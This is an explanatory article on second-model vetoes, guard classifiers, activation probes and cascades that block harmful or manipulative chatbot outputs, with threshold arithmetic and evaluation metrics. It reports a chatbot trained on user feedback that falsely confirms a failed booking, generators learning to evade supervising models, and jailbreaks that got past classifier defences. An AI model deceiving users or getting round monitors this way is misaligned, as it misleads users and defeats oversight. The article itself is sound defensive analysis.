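# Using a second language model to veto another model's harmful or manipulative outputs

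## What a second-model veto is and what it is meant to stop

A second-model veto is a safety measure in which one language model reads another's output and decides whether to block it. In a running product, the veto keeps a blocked response from reaching the user. During training, it keeps the response out of what the first model learns to repeat. Developers use it to try to stop both openly dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon, and manipulation, which is much harder to spot.

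Suppose a user wants to fly from San Francisco to Bali in June and gives a chatbot the dates. The chatbot calls a booking tool, which returns an error because the flight database is temporarily down. The user sees neither the tool call nor the error. Admitting the failure would disappoint the user, but if the chatbot falsely confirms the booking, the user thanks it and discovers the problem only at the airport. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a training experiment built around 12,800 requests of this kind, for flights, hotels, restaurants and events.

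A second model receives the transcript, including the user's messages, the tool call, the error and the chatbot's reply, with an instruction to judge only the chatbot's part. For the booking cases, Williams and colleagues added a note explaining that the user could not see the tool's messages and that hiding an error was an example of deception. The correct verdict is plainly "harmful" when the second model can see both the error and the false confirmation. The same reply would look like good service if the transcript left out the tool's messages, so the choice of what to show the second model matters at least as much as how capable that model is.

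What happens after a veto depends on whether it is used in deployment or in training. In deployment, when real people are using the chatbot, the surrounding software withholds the reply, and the user might get a stock apology or a second attempt. In training, the user (often a simulated one) may already have read and approved of the reply, and the veto applies afterwards to the recorded conversation. The developer can discard the conversation, keep it as an example of what to avoid, or lower its reward. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes both uses for a detector of manipulative language, which can filter a model's outputs or supply the reward in training.

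The generator is the model whose outputs need checking, here the chatbot. The supervising model reads those outputs and returns a verdict or a score. A veto is a verdict that stops an output from reaching a user or from entering the generator's training. If the supervising model returns a score, the developer has to choose a threshold above which an output is vetoed. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) had a supervising model score outputs from 0 to 10, and set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the acceptable outputs in a validation sample.

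A missed harm is a harmful output that the supervising model lets through, and a false block is a harmless output that it vetoes. Lowering the threshold for a veto reduces missed harms but increases false blocks. The best threshold may differ between deployment and training. A missed harm in deployment reaches one reader, but in training it teaches the generator behavior that it may repeat in many later conversations. A false block in deployment deprives someone of a useful answer, while in training it removes only one of the many examples the developer usually has.

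### Turning a language model into a judge

A veto needs a classification, but a language model produces text, so the developer has to get a classification from that text. The quick way is prompting, in which the developer writes an instruction, pastes in the transcript and asks for an answer in a fixed form. In their simplest prompt, Williams and colleagues asked for a 1 if the chatbot's responses were harmful and a 0 if they were not. A longer prompt listed principles on rights, privacy, lawfulness and so on. They also tried a harm rating from 1 to 5, for which they used the probabilities that the supervising model assigned to the possible answers as well as the answer itself. If the model puts 70% of its probability on 1 and 30% on 5, for example, the weighted average is 2.2. That is enough for a veto at their chosen threshold of 2, whereas the answer "1" alone would hide the model's doubt.

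Fine-tuning takes more work. The developer continues training the model on labelled examples, somewhere between a hundred and ten thousand according to El-Sayed and colleagues, until it reliably sorts text into the desired categories. Most fine-tuned classifiers had dealt with hate speech, insults and similar content, but by 2024 Jigsaw, which develops a widely used toxicity filter, had built some for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. Prompting lets a developer change the rules by editing a paragraph, but El-Sayed and colleagues regarded prompted classifiers as a weak defence against a determined adversary, since researchers had shown how to exploit them. Instead of a second language model, some developers use a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text.

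In training, the generator writes many replies, some source of feedback scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. In each round, Williams and colleagues treated the sixteenth of conversations that simulated users rated highest as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. The procedure does not distinguish a reply that deserved its approval from one that fooled the person who gave it. This makes the feedback gameable, meaning that a model can earn high scores by harmful means, such as flattery or a lie the user cannot check. The pleased traveller's rating would put the false confirmation among the positive examples, and the veto is meant to remove it. Discarding the conversation only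 stops the generator from learning from it, whereas using it as a negative example or cutting its reward pushes the generator away from such replies.

### Why use a separate model

A second model costs more than asking the generator to check its own work, but one argument for it is that the generator's main task can conflict with checking. In the booking experiment, the generator's instructions made a great user experience the primary goal, and the simulated users disliked errors. A supervising model has a different prompt and a narrower objective, and nobody scores it on the traveller's satisfaction. It is also easier to maintain, because a developer can rewrite its prompt or move its threshold without retraining the generator and risking changes in the rest of the generator's behaviour.

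The conversation itself can also put pressure on a model. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that language models endorsed a user's counterargument more often when the user raised it as a follow-up than when both positions were presented together for evaluation. The models were more likely to give way when the counterargument included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong, and casual pushback swayed them more than formal criticism did. A supervising model reads the exchange, but the user is not talking to it.

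The most direct evidence comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which held an action fixed and changed only where it appeared. The model rated the action either within the conversation where it had produced it or in a fresh conversation, where the action was presented as coming from the user. Across ten models, ratings tended to be more lenient in the original conversation. When rating code patches in a fresh conversation, models scored a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the rating came in a later turn of the original conversation, and to 89% when it came in the same turn as the patch. In another test, models became five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Giving them more room to reason did not reliably help.

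These effects are large, but they support using a new context more directly than using a separate model. The experiments compared the same model in an old context and a new one, so a second copy of the generator with a clean transcript would get much of the benefit. Simply telling a model that it had written the action did not produce the bias. Most of the tests concerned code and tool use, although Khullar and colleagues saw a similar leniency when models rated how harmful essays were.

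Using a different model does seem to add something beyond a clean context. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured how much the defects reported by two reviewers overlapped. The overlap was 52.2% when one model did both reviews and 37% to 46% when different models did them. Using different models therefore improves coverage, but the reviews are hardly independent. The figures also cover only what the reviewers found, not whether they make the same mistakes.

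The evidence on shared mistakes is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A developer who chooses a stronger supervising model may therefore get one with the same blind spots as the generator.

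Agreement between models can hide such errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had two models judge the same claims, each paired with its logical opposite so that exactly one of the two was true. A simple check can catch a judge that contradicts itself by accepting both. But if both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, there is no contradiction to find. Choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not solve this problem. The setting was also easier than one in which a model judges text the other has written, where errors may be more correlated.

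Using a separate model as the supervisor also does not stop a generator in training from adapting to it. Wong and colleagues found that a model can learn to get around a supervising model that had looked highly accurate beforehand.

### Dangerous content and manipulation

Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous because of the information they contain. A supervising model that knows enough chemistry or engineering can often recognise that information without knowing who asked or how they felt when they read the answer. The text is enough to judge clear cases, but the asker's purpose matters in some borderline ones.

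Manipulation concerns how an output influences someone. El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. An output counts as rational persuasion if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is likely to have the same kind of effect, but does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. One response can contain both, as in their example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

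Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of someone who wants their partner to clean the house and invents a visit from their mother. The partner then makes a rational decision based on a false premise. The false booking confirmation is also deception. But a chatbot can manipulate without saying anything false, by playing on guilt or temptation.

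Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues define it as intentional, hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes problems with each. Nagging and peer pressure are standard examples of manipulation, but they are not hidden and need not involve trickery. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence is too broad, since graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body appeal to feeling and are not obviously manipulative. The pressure account fits nagging well but does not easily cover quiet misdirection.

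El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is easier to apply because it requires neither intent nor concealment, so a developer doesn't first have to settle whether a generator intends anything. It does not remove the disagreement, though. Two careful people could still write different instructions for a supervising model, or label the same training examples differently, without either making a simple mistake.

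Even with an agreed definition of manipulation, the text often lacks the facts needed to apply it. In the booking experiment, Williams and colleagues saw the generator respond to a failed booking by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That is sensible advice if a storm is coming, but on a mild day it steers the user away from a booking that the chatbot could not make. Because the wording is the same in both cases, the supervising model would need the forecast to tell them apart. Appeals to guilt raise a similar problem, since making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulative at all if the plan is seriously immoral, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

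Sometimes judging an output requires a fact about the person. El-Sayed and colleagues, who distinguish the harm of being manipulated from the harm of what a person is persuaded to do, observe that encouragement to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. The evidence may also lie in what the generator left out, or in small steps over a long conversation that each seem minor. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call manipulation "dyadic" because whether an attempt succeeds depends on the human as well as the model, so tests of text alone cannot show whether it will succeed.

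Williams and colleagues encountered this problem when they used a language model to judge how harmful the trained chatbot's replies were. In the milder scenarios, such as overeating and overspending, the judge model rated encouragement as harmful only if its input included a note describing the user as gullible.

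## Blocking harmful responses before or while users read them

The best-documented vetoes in live products mostly avoid this problem because their developers built them to catch dangerous information rather than manipulation. They are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and, more recently, with cyberattacks. They are difficult to run for other reasons: some users deliberately try to get past them, while nearly everyone else is asking something harmless and expects a reply to start appearing at once.

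Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, was an early public example of a "guard model". Meta fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to read a user's prompt or a chatbot's response alongside a list of risk categories, then write "safe" or "unsafe" followed by any categories that applied. The probability it assigned to "unsafe" could serve as a score. Developers could download the model and run it alongside their own chatbot. Later systems kept the basic idea but had to check text while the generator was still writing it, at a cost a company could bear across millions of conversations.

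### From request to verdict

Many products check the user's request before the generator writes anything. Blocking a request at this stage takes little computation, but it isn't a veto of an output, and some requests are ambiguous until the generator answers them. If the request passes, the generator starts writing and the software sends its text to the supervising model, either piece by piece or once the reply is complete.

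The developer also has to decide whether to send the second model the user's request along with the reply. Without the request, a harmful reply can look harmless, as in the booking example, but a longer input takes more compute to check.

Developers often set the threshold for the supervising model's score by deciding how many false blocks they can tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a team at Anthropic tried many pairs of thresholds for two classifiers, one reading requests and one reading replies. They kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false blocks. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the rate of false blocks. The limit was 5% for single questions and for a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious.

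In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false blocks on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false blocks on harmless questions about cybersecurity. They would therefore accept a rise of almost ten percentage points in missed attacks to avoid a one-point rise in false blocks on ordinary traffic. This trade-off can be reasonable because real attacks are so rare that even a low rate of false blocks can affect far more people than the attacks do. The weights give a security professional asking about a software flaw much less protection from false blocks than someone asking for help with a spreadsheet.

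When a score exceeds the threshold, the software may refuse the request, cut off a reply already on the screen, or pass the exchange to a slower and more accurate supervising model. It may also send the request to a less capable generator, or save the conversation for people to examine later. The choice affects where the threshold should be, because a user who gets a slightly weaker answer loses less than one who gets no answer.

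### Classifiers trained from a written list of rules

Sharma and colleagues started with a list, written in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden content, which they called a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, forbidden content included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while permitted content included explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The permitted examples are needed to limit false blocks, because a classifier that saw chemistry only in forbidden examples could learn to flag the whole subject.

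The team generated training data from the list using a "helpful-only" model, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This model wrote requests across all the categories and both harmful and harmless replies to each, and another model removed any refusals. The team then created more examples by translating and rephrasing the originals and applying known evasion techniques, and had a model invent further attacks. Harmless material collected from contractors helped limit false blocks. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new data without waiting for examples from real users.

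The team fine-tuned two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the whole request. The output classifier reads only the reply and produces a new score after every token (a word or word fragment). The input classifier also learned to block requests meant to make the reply unreadable to the output classifier.

Anthropic tested the approach with two different systems, whose results are easily confused. The first was a prototype covering CBRN weapons. The company invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and submitted 113 reports. No report had all ten questions answered in even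 half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine had more than six answered at that level. No participant got more than six questions answered in the full detail of an unguarded model, even when all of that participant's reports were combined.

The prototype showed that a veto could be very hard to beat, but it would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it impractical for any product. The partial successes are hard to interpret because a language model graded the answers against a list of expected details. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so some high-scoring answers were probably much less useful than their scores implied.

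Anthropic designed the second system to be practical. It trained the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of permitted content and a narrower target, chemical weapons. With these classifiers, the chatbot refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of types not used in training, compared with 14% without them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. They caught more attacks than three versions of a prompted classifier based on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with fewer extra refusals and less compute, which supports fine-tuning over prompting for a job this specialised.

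However, the 95% comes from an automated test with a fixed set of attacks, and nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking this second system. The low rate of false blocks also depends on the narrow subject, and Sharma and colleagues reported a more noticeable rise on chemistry questions. When they applied the improved method to the full CBRN list, the rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

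They also measured how much each part of the defence contributed, using a sample of the human testers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against the helpful-only model and 14% against the ordinary chatbot, which was trained to refuse harmful requests. An input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction therefore came from blocking requests, but checking replies stopped three-quarters of the attacks that still got through.

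### Reading the question with the answer

The weak point of this design was that neither classifier saw both the request and the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that further testing at Anthropic found harmful replies that looked innocent without the request, and requests whose purpose became clear only once the generator began to answer.

They addressed this with an exchange classifier, which scores the request first and then scores the reply as it appears, a batch of tokens at a time, taking the request into account. This required no special training because the existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, in which a much smaller model scored the replies.

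The new round of testing used eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of them answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on the old pair and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Four of the attacks on the old pair worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

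Two finds are too few for a precise comparison. The systems were also guarding different chatbots, although Anthropic's earlier work suggests that the classifier matters more than the chatbot behind it. Still, the direction of the result is what one would expect, because a harmful reply is easier to disguise when the classifier isn't also given the question.

### Screening everything cheaply

Running a capable model over every token of every conversation takes a lot of compute, and almost all of it is used on harmless text. A cascade avoids much of this by using a first stage that needs little compute to read everything and escalate suspicious exchanges to a better second stage, which decides whether to block. Because the first stage doesn't block anything itself, its threshold can be low enough to catch nearly every known attack, though this causes many false alarms.

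In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage needed about a third of the compute that the second would need for the same traffic, and it escalated about 10% of that traffic. If running the second stage on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but much of that reduction came from a newer second-stage model and better engineering, which alone cut compute by a factor of three. The first stage accounted for 77% of the compute that remained, so any further large reduction had to come from there.

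They replaced it with a probe. For each token, the probe multiplies the generator's activations by a set of learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. This takes very little extra computation because the generator produces the activations anyway. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, about 20,000 times fewer than the roughly 8 billion needed by even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters.

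The probe also nearly matched the accuracy of a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, although it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The mistakes of the probe and the Haiku classifier overlapped less than those of two separate language models. This complements the finding that language models tend to share blind spots. The probe and the classifier learned from much the same examples, but the probe reads the generator's internal state while the classifier reads the words.

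The final system therefore uses both. The probe scores everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges the software does not simply take the classifier's verdict. It combines the two scores as

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

where each score is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of harm. Suppose the probe puts the probability of harm at 90% (a logit of 2.2) and the classifier puts it at 20% (a logit of −1.4). The weighted average is about 0.58, which converts back to a probability of 64%. If the classifier had said 2%, the combined probability would be 37%. A very confident classifier can thus overrule the probe, while a mildly doubtful one cannot.

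Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, with the compute of the original pair of classifiers set at 100:

| Design | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
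| Probe, then probe and classifier averaged | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The last design used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. They found no single method that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Paid testers had also found no such method against the two-stage cascade, but experts outside that programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme can therefore miss universal jailbreaks that exist.

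The final design clearly saves compute, but there is little evidence that it protects better than the other new designs. Testers made one find in 198,000 attempts, but they would have expected fewer than two at the two-stage cascade's rate, so the difference proves little. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, when the system ran in "shadow" mode, recording verdicts without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the older design's rate was 0.073% in their own like-for-like comparison, so the improvement is much smaller. Both intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

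Google's system works similarly. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They studied only prompts and left probes on the model's outputs for future work. Their cascade passes a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and uses a prompted language model to decide the cases in between. Unlike Anthropic's probe, Google's can block an exchange on its own if its score is high enough. In both systems, exchanges with low probe scores never reach the second stage, so it cannot catch any harmful ones among them.

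When Google's cascade sent about 8% of requests to the language model, it had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, at around a fiftieth of the language model's cost. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Long prompts were the main engineering problem. A programmer may paste in hundreds of thousands of tokens of code with one harmful request among them. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of such attacks, because the many harmless tokens pulled the average down. A probe that relied on its highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, because a longer text is more likely to contain a few high scores by chance. The researchers settled on a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the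 highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts worked about as well overall but cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. When another model rewrote the attacks to disguise them, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the supervising model, missed 21%. Those rates are much worse than Anthropic's, but the subject is harder because a request to attack a system can look very much like a request to defend one. Google still drew on the work to put probes into production.

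### Halting a reply midway

Chatbots usually stream their replies, showing each piece of text as the generator writes it. To keep users from seeing anything harmful, a supervising model must either check the complete reply before the software shows any of it, or judge unfinished text.

Suppose a user asks why a certain industrial chemical requires a licence. The generator spends 120 tokens on the history of the rules, then starts explaining how to buy the chemical without a licence. The supervising model scores every token and vetoes the reply if the score passes 0.6. The score stays near 0.05 during the history, climbs to 0.3 by token 126 and passes 0.6 at token 132. The software stops the reply there, instead of letting it run to its full 400 tokens, and adds a short notice. The user has read a sound explanation of the law and 11 tokens of forbidden advice, which is about half a sentence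 and probably useless.

Checking sentence by sentence, as the streaming guard SentGuard does, gives the supervising model a complete thought to judge. If the first harmful sentence runs from token 121 to token 150 and the software holds each sentence until its verdict arrives, the user sees none of it, but all text appears one sentence at a time, about 0.6 seconds late for a sentence of that length. If the software shows the sentence while it waits for the verdict, all 30 tokens reach the user. Holding back the whole reply would also prevent any exposure, but every user would wait eight seconds before seeing any text, including the vast majority who asked for nothing harmful.

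The harm done by showing users part of a response before blocking it depends on the content. Half a sentence about a complicated chemical process helps an attacker very little, which is one reason token-by-token checks suit weapons information. But a single cruel or manipulative sentence may already have hurt or influenced the reader by the time the software removes it.

Smoothing scores across tokens also adds a delay. One token can get a high score by accident, so Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on averages over 16 tokens. If the logit jumps from −4 to +4 when the harm begins, a 16-token average needs eight harmful tokens to reach zero, where harm and no harm are equally likely. In deployment, they use a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens and requires storing only one number. This average also reduces false blocks but slightly delays detection.

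A guard can instead predict harm before it appears. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier partly does this, since at every token it estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. StreamGuard, another streaming guard, is designed mainly to make such forecasts from partial answers. With a good forecast, a guard could stop the example reply at token 115, before it gives any forbidden advice.

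Many harmful and harmless replies begin in the same way. If half of the replies that open with the history of a chemical's regulation go on to something forbidden, the best forecast during the opening is 50%, even though the opening itself is harmless. A low threshold would then cut off all the good answers along with the bad ones. Cunningham and colleagues regarded this as a flaw in the usual training method and changed it so that a token's share of the training penalty is proportional to the exponential of its logit. A token at +4 counts nearly 3,000 times as much as one at −4. The probe is therefore penalized very little for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a reply that later turns harmful, but heavily for giving a high score anywhere in a harmless reply. The resulting probe gives high scores only once the harm appears, which makes sense when a few exposed tokens do little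 damage and every false alarm cuts off a legitimate answer.

Software cannot take back a decision to stop a streamed reply, so the decision depends on the highest score so far. A long reply therefore has more chances than a short one to cross the threshold by accident. Sharma and colleagues accounted for this in training by first judging each token's score separately, because learning is more stable that way, and then gradually shifting to judging the highest score up to that point.

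Ordinary accuracy figures don't show most of these differences. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised an alarm at any point in the reply, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. An alarm on the last line would count as a success even though the user had already read everything else. To measure whether the veto comes in time, testers need labels that mark where the harm begins. They can then measure what share of harmful replies the veto stops by that point and how many harmful tokens reach the user in the rest. They also need to count halts that come too early, because otherwise a guard that stops every reply at the first word would get a perfect score.

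Errors in the surrounding software can also delay a block. During the 2025 test of the Anthropic prototype, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through each time the classifier correctly flagged a response. This made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

### Vetoes in current models

Veto systems largely decide what the public can do with Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model sold under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is that Mythos's safeguards are more permissive,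 mainly in those two subjects.

Anthropic described the mechanism when it launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Separate AI classifiers checked for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, meaning attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. They did not check for manipulation. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place and the user received a notice.

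A false block does much less harm with this kind of fallback, so Anthropic set thresholds that allowed more of them. The classifiers triggered in just under 5% of sessions, and at first they covered most requests about biology and chemistry. That rate is far higher than the 0.05% in the January paper, but the two are not directly comparable because the January figure counts queries rather than sessions and that system covered only CBRN weapons.

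The safeguards changed repeatedly in the months after the launch. A jailbreak prompted US export controls that took the models off the market for a time. When they returned, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and gives little indication of how well the classifier would block new ones. In August, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company loosened its biology safeguards to reduce false positives. This cut the number of blocks by about 85%, but the safeguards still barred work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology.

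Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are sold with different safeguards but share the same weights, so comparing them also makes it possible to measure how much a veto lowers performance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that stepped in on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models reports fewer false blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, though Fable's safeguards were still more likely to step in than those on Claude Opus 5.

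A bounty programme for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. paddo notes that every successful attack in the company's own tests of the 5.1 models ran on the fallback model. Passing suspicious requests to a weaker model therefore limits the harm but doesn't eliminate it, and the fallback's replies also need a veto.

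In its June announcement, Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. Detection requires evidence from more than one exchange, since an attacker can spread a project over many requests that each look acceptable. The company therefore keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, including that of business customers, and uses it to look for new attacks and false blocks. It has also invited researchers to report new jailbreaks and proposed a common scale for their severity, because a method that unlocks one minor answer calls for a different response from one that removes the safeguards altogether. Anthropic reported that testers had found no jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1.

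OpenAI also uses a two-stage design. Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage for biology as a fast classifier that decides only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a second check that uses more compute begins. Anthropic's first stage screens for signs of an attack instead. Sorting by topic is simpler and harder to fool by rewording a request, but it sends all biology content, including students' homework, to the second stage.

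OpenAI announced additional misuse protections for GPT-6 Astra, along with monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, similar to how Anthropic reserves Mythos for approved organisations. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview reports that Astra itself handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. A safer generator produces fewer harmful outputs for a veto to catch, but in Anthropic's 2025 tests, the classifiers stopped far more attacks than the generator's own training did.

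## Measuring whether a veto works

Anthropic measures its classifiers' refusals on ordinary traffic in hundredths of a percentage point because harmful responses are so rare. If one response in a thousand is harmful, a supervising model that never vetoed anything would still be right 99.9% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging a veto, and developers use rates that separate its two kinds of mistake:

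- sensitivity = harmful outputs vetoed ÷ all harmful outputs
- specificity = harmless outputs passed ÷ all harmless outputs
- false-positive rate = harmless outputs vetoed ÷ all harmless outputs = 1 − specificity
- precision = harmful outputs vetoed ÷ all outputs vetoed

Unlike sensitivity and the false-positive rate, precision depends directly on how common harmful outputs are. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 responses, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A veto with a sensitivity of 95% stops 950 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, it also blocks 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless responses. Only 950 of the 5,945 vetoes are justified, so precision is about 16%.

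| | False-positive rate 0.5% | False-positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses stopped | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful responses missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless responses blocked | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 16% | about 66% |

Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth raises precision to about 66%. Perfect sensitivity would have raised it only to 17%. The general formula shows why:

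precision = (sensitivity × h) ÷ (sensitivity × h + false-positive rate × (1 − h))

where h is the share of all outputs that are harmful. When harm is rare, more than half of the vetoes will be mistakes unless the false-positive rate is below roughly h itself. A production system that expects one harmful response in a thousand therefore needs a false-positive rate below about 0.1%.

Published test sets contain a much higher proportion of harmful responses than real traffic does. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) evaluates a streaming guard on six English test sets in which 17% to 57% of the responses are harmful. Like most developers of guard models, Lenin and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. On a test set that is half harmful, the veto with a 0.5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99.5% and an F1 of 97 out of 100.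 The same veto would have an F1 of 27 on the million responses above.

The false-positive rate can also vary between test sets, because some harmless text is much easier to mistake for harmful text. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 4.9% of the harmless responses in one of the six sets and 27% in another. Neither figure predicts how often it would interrupt ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe, so a developer needs to measure that on a large sample of the product's own traffic.

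### Four measures of success

A developer who reports that a veto works may mean that its verdicts are accurate on a fixed test set, that little harm remains in the outputs it passes, that determined testers rarely get harmful outputs from the whole system, or that ordinary users lose little. A veto can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Accuracy on a fixed test set is the easiest to measure, since the developer can compare every candidate supervising model on the same labelled examples. It describes the supervising model alone, usually on text from models other than the one it will check.

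The share of outputs that are harmful after a veto depends heavily on the share that were harmful before it. Suppose a generator has learned harmful behavior in training, and 600 of its 1,000 latest conversations are harmful. A supervising model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% vetoes 480 harmful conversations and 20 harmless ones. Of the 500 conversations that pass, 120 (24%) are harmful, even though the filter removed four-fifths of the harmful conversations and 96% of its vetoes were correct. The better veto from the earlier example, with 95% sensitivity, would still leave 30 harmful conversations among 428, or 7%. On the million chatbot responses, the same veto left about one harmful response in 20,000.

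If the developer checks the remaining 500 conversations with the same supervising model, the check will find no harm, because that model has already passed all of them. The developer would need a different judge to find the 120 harmful ones.

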